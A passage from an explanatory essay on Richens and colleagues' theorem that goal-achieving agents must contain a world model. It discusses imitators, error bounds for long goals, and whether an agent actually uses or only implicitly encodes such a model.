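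The result about agents with immediate goals may not carry over to next-step prediction, even though both look only one step ahead, because a predictor has to get probabilities right, not just choose the best action. Which probabilities it has to get right depends on the training data. A list of chess moves trains a model to predict the expert's actions. A robot's log that also includes what happened after each action trains the model directly on transition probabilities, so no theorem is needed to explain why it would learn them.

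Suppose, though, that an imitator did match an expert across many goals, doing whatever the expert would do even in situations that no expert has recorded. If the expert is good enough for the theorem to apply, the theorem also applies to the imitator, because the two make the same choices. A language model that accepts instructions is closer to this than a chess model that only predicts moves in ordinary games. But few records are likely to show anyone trying to open a door at most 7 times in 25 attempts. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of goals would also suffice, and leave the search for them to future work.

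The match would also have to be very close. Suppose the expert is the best possible agent, each part of a goal takes one step, and the imitator makes a fatal mistake once in every 1,000 steps on average. It then succeeds 0.999ⁿ times as often as the expert. For a transition with probability 0.5, the 2025 theorem gives these maximum errors:

| Parts in the longest goals | Imitator's success relative to the expert | Maximum error |
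|---|---|---|
| 51 | 95% | 0.10 |
| 1,001 | 37% | 0.04 |
| 5,001 | 0.7% | 0.12 |

Longer goals depend more precisely on how the world works, but they also give the imitator more chances to fail. At this rate of mistakes, the guarantee never gets much better than 0.04. The imitator might know the world more accurately than the theorem can show.

Even a perfect match would show only what the imitator had learned about the world, not why the expert acts. Richens and colleagues point out that planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to find the goal. Their theorem uses a policy and its goals to find the world model. It doesn't show how the expert reasons, and because it takes the goals as given, it doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of inferring them from behavior.

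### Whether the system uses the model

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves a world model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. An observer asks the agent about many goals, finds where its choices switch, and calculates the probabilities from those points, but the agent itself may never do anything similar.

This is still better evidence than showing that an agent behaves as if it had a model. Older results, such as Leonard Savage's, derive beliefs and goals from an agent's choices if those choices are consistent in certain ways. Richens and colleagues say one might be able to assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. Their theorem recovers probabilities that must match the real world, and a random agent would not meet its premise.

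An agent could also pass by storing answers instead of a model. To answer all the questions about the lever with 25 pulls, it only has to store the number 7, the point at which it should switch from the lamp to the bell. That number is a rough estimate of how often the lever works, so here storing the answers differs little from knowing the fact. The difference matters when the agent faces a new task, because it might store one number for these questions and an unrelated rule for escaping through the same door.

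An agent that can achieve every goal could not practically store a separate answer for each one. By Cifuentes's formula, a world with only two states and two actions has on the order of 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ goals with up to three parts, far too many for any table. The agent would need a general method, and planning with a single world model is an obvious candidate. But the theorem's proof uses only a small set of special goals, and real agents succeed at only some goals, so they might instead use a collection of narrower methods.

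A network's activations determine its choices, so anything an observer can recover from those choices must also be in the activations. The theorem does not establish what form the information takes there. It could be spread across the answers to thousands of different goals, with no part of the network where a probe could read it. Editing activations gives more direct evidence that a model uses the information. For example, erasing a piece from the chess model's internal board changed which moves it made.

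An agent's choices can also reveal less than it knows. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent knows its world well but plans badly, a probe could find knowledge that their method misses. Similarly, Leela's network sometimes ranked the correct move first in a middle layer but then chose another.
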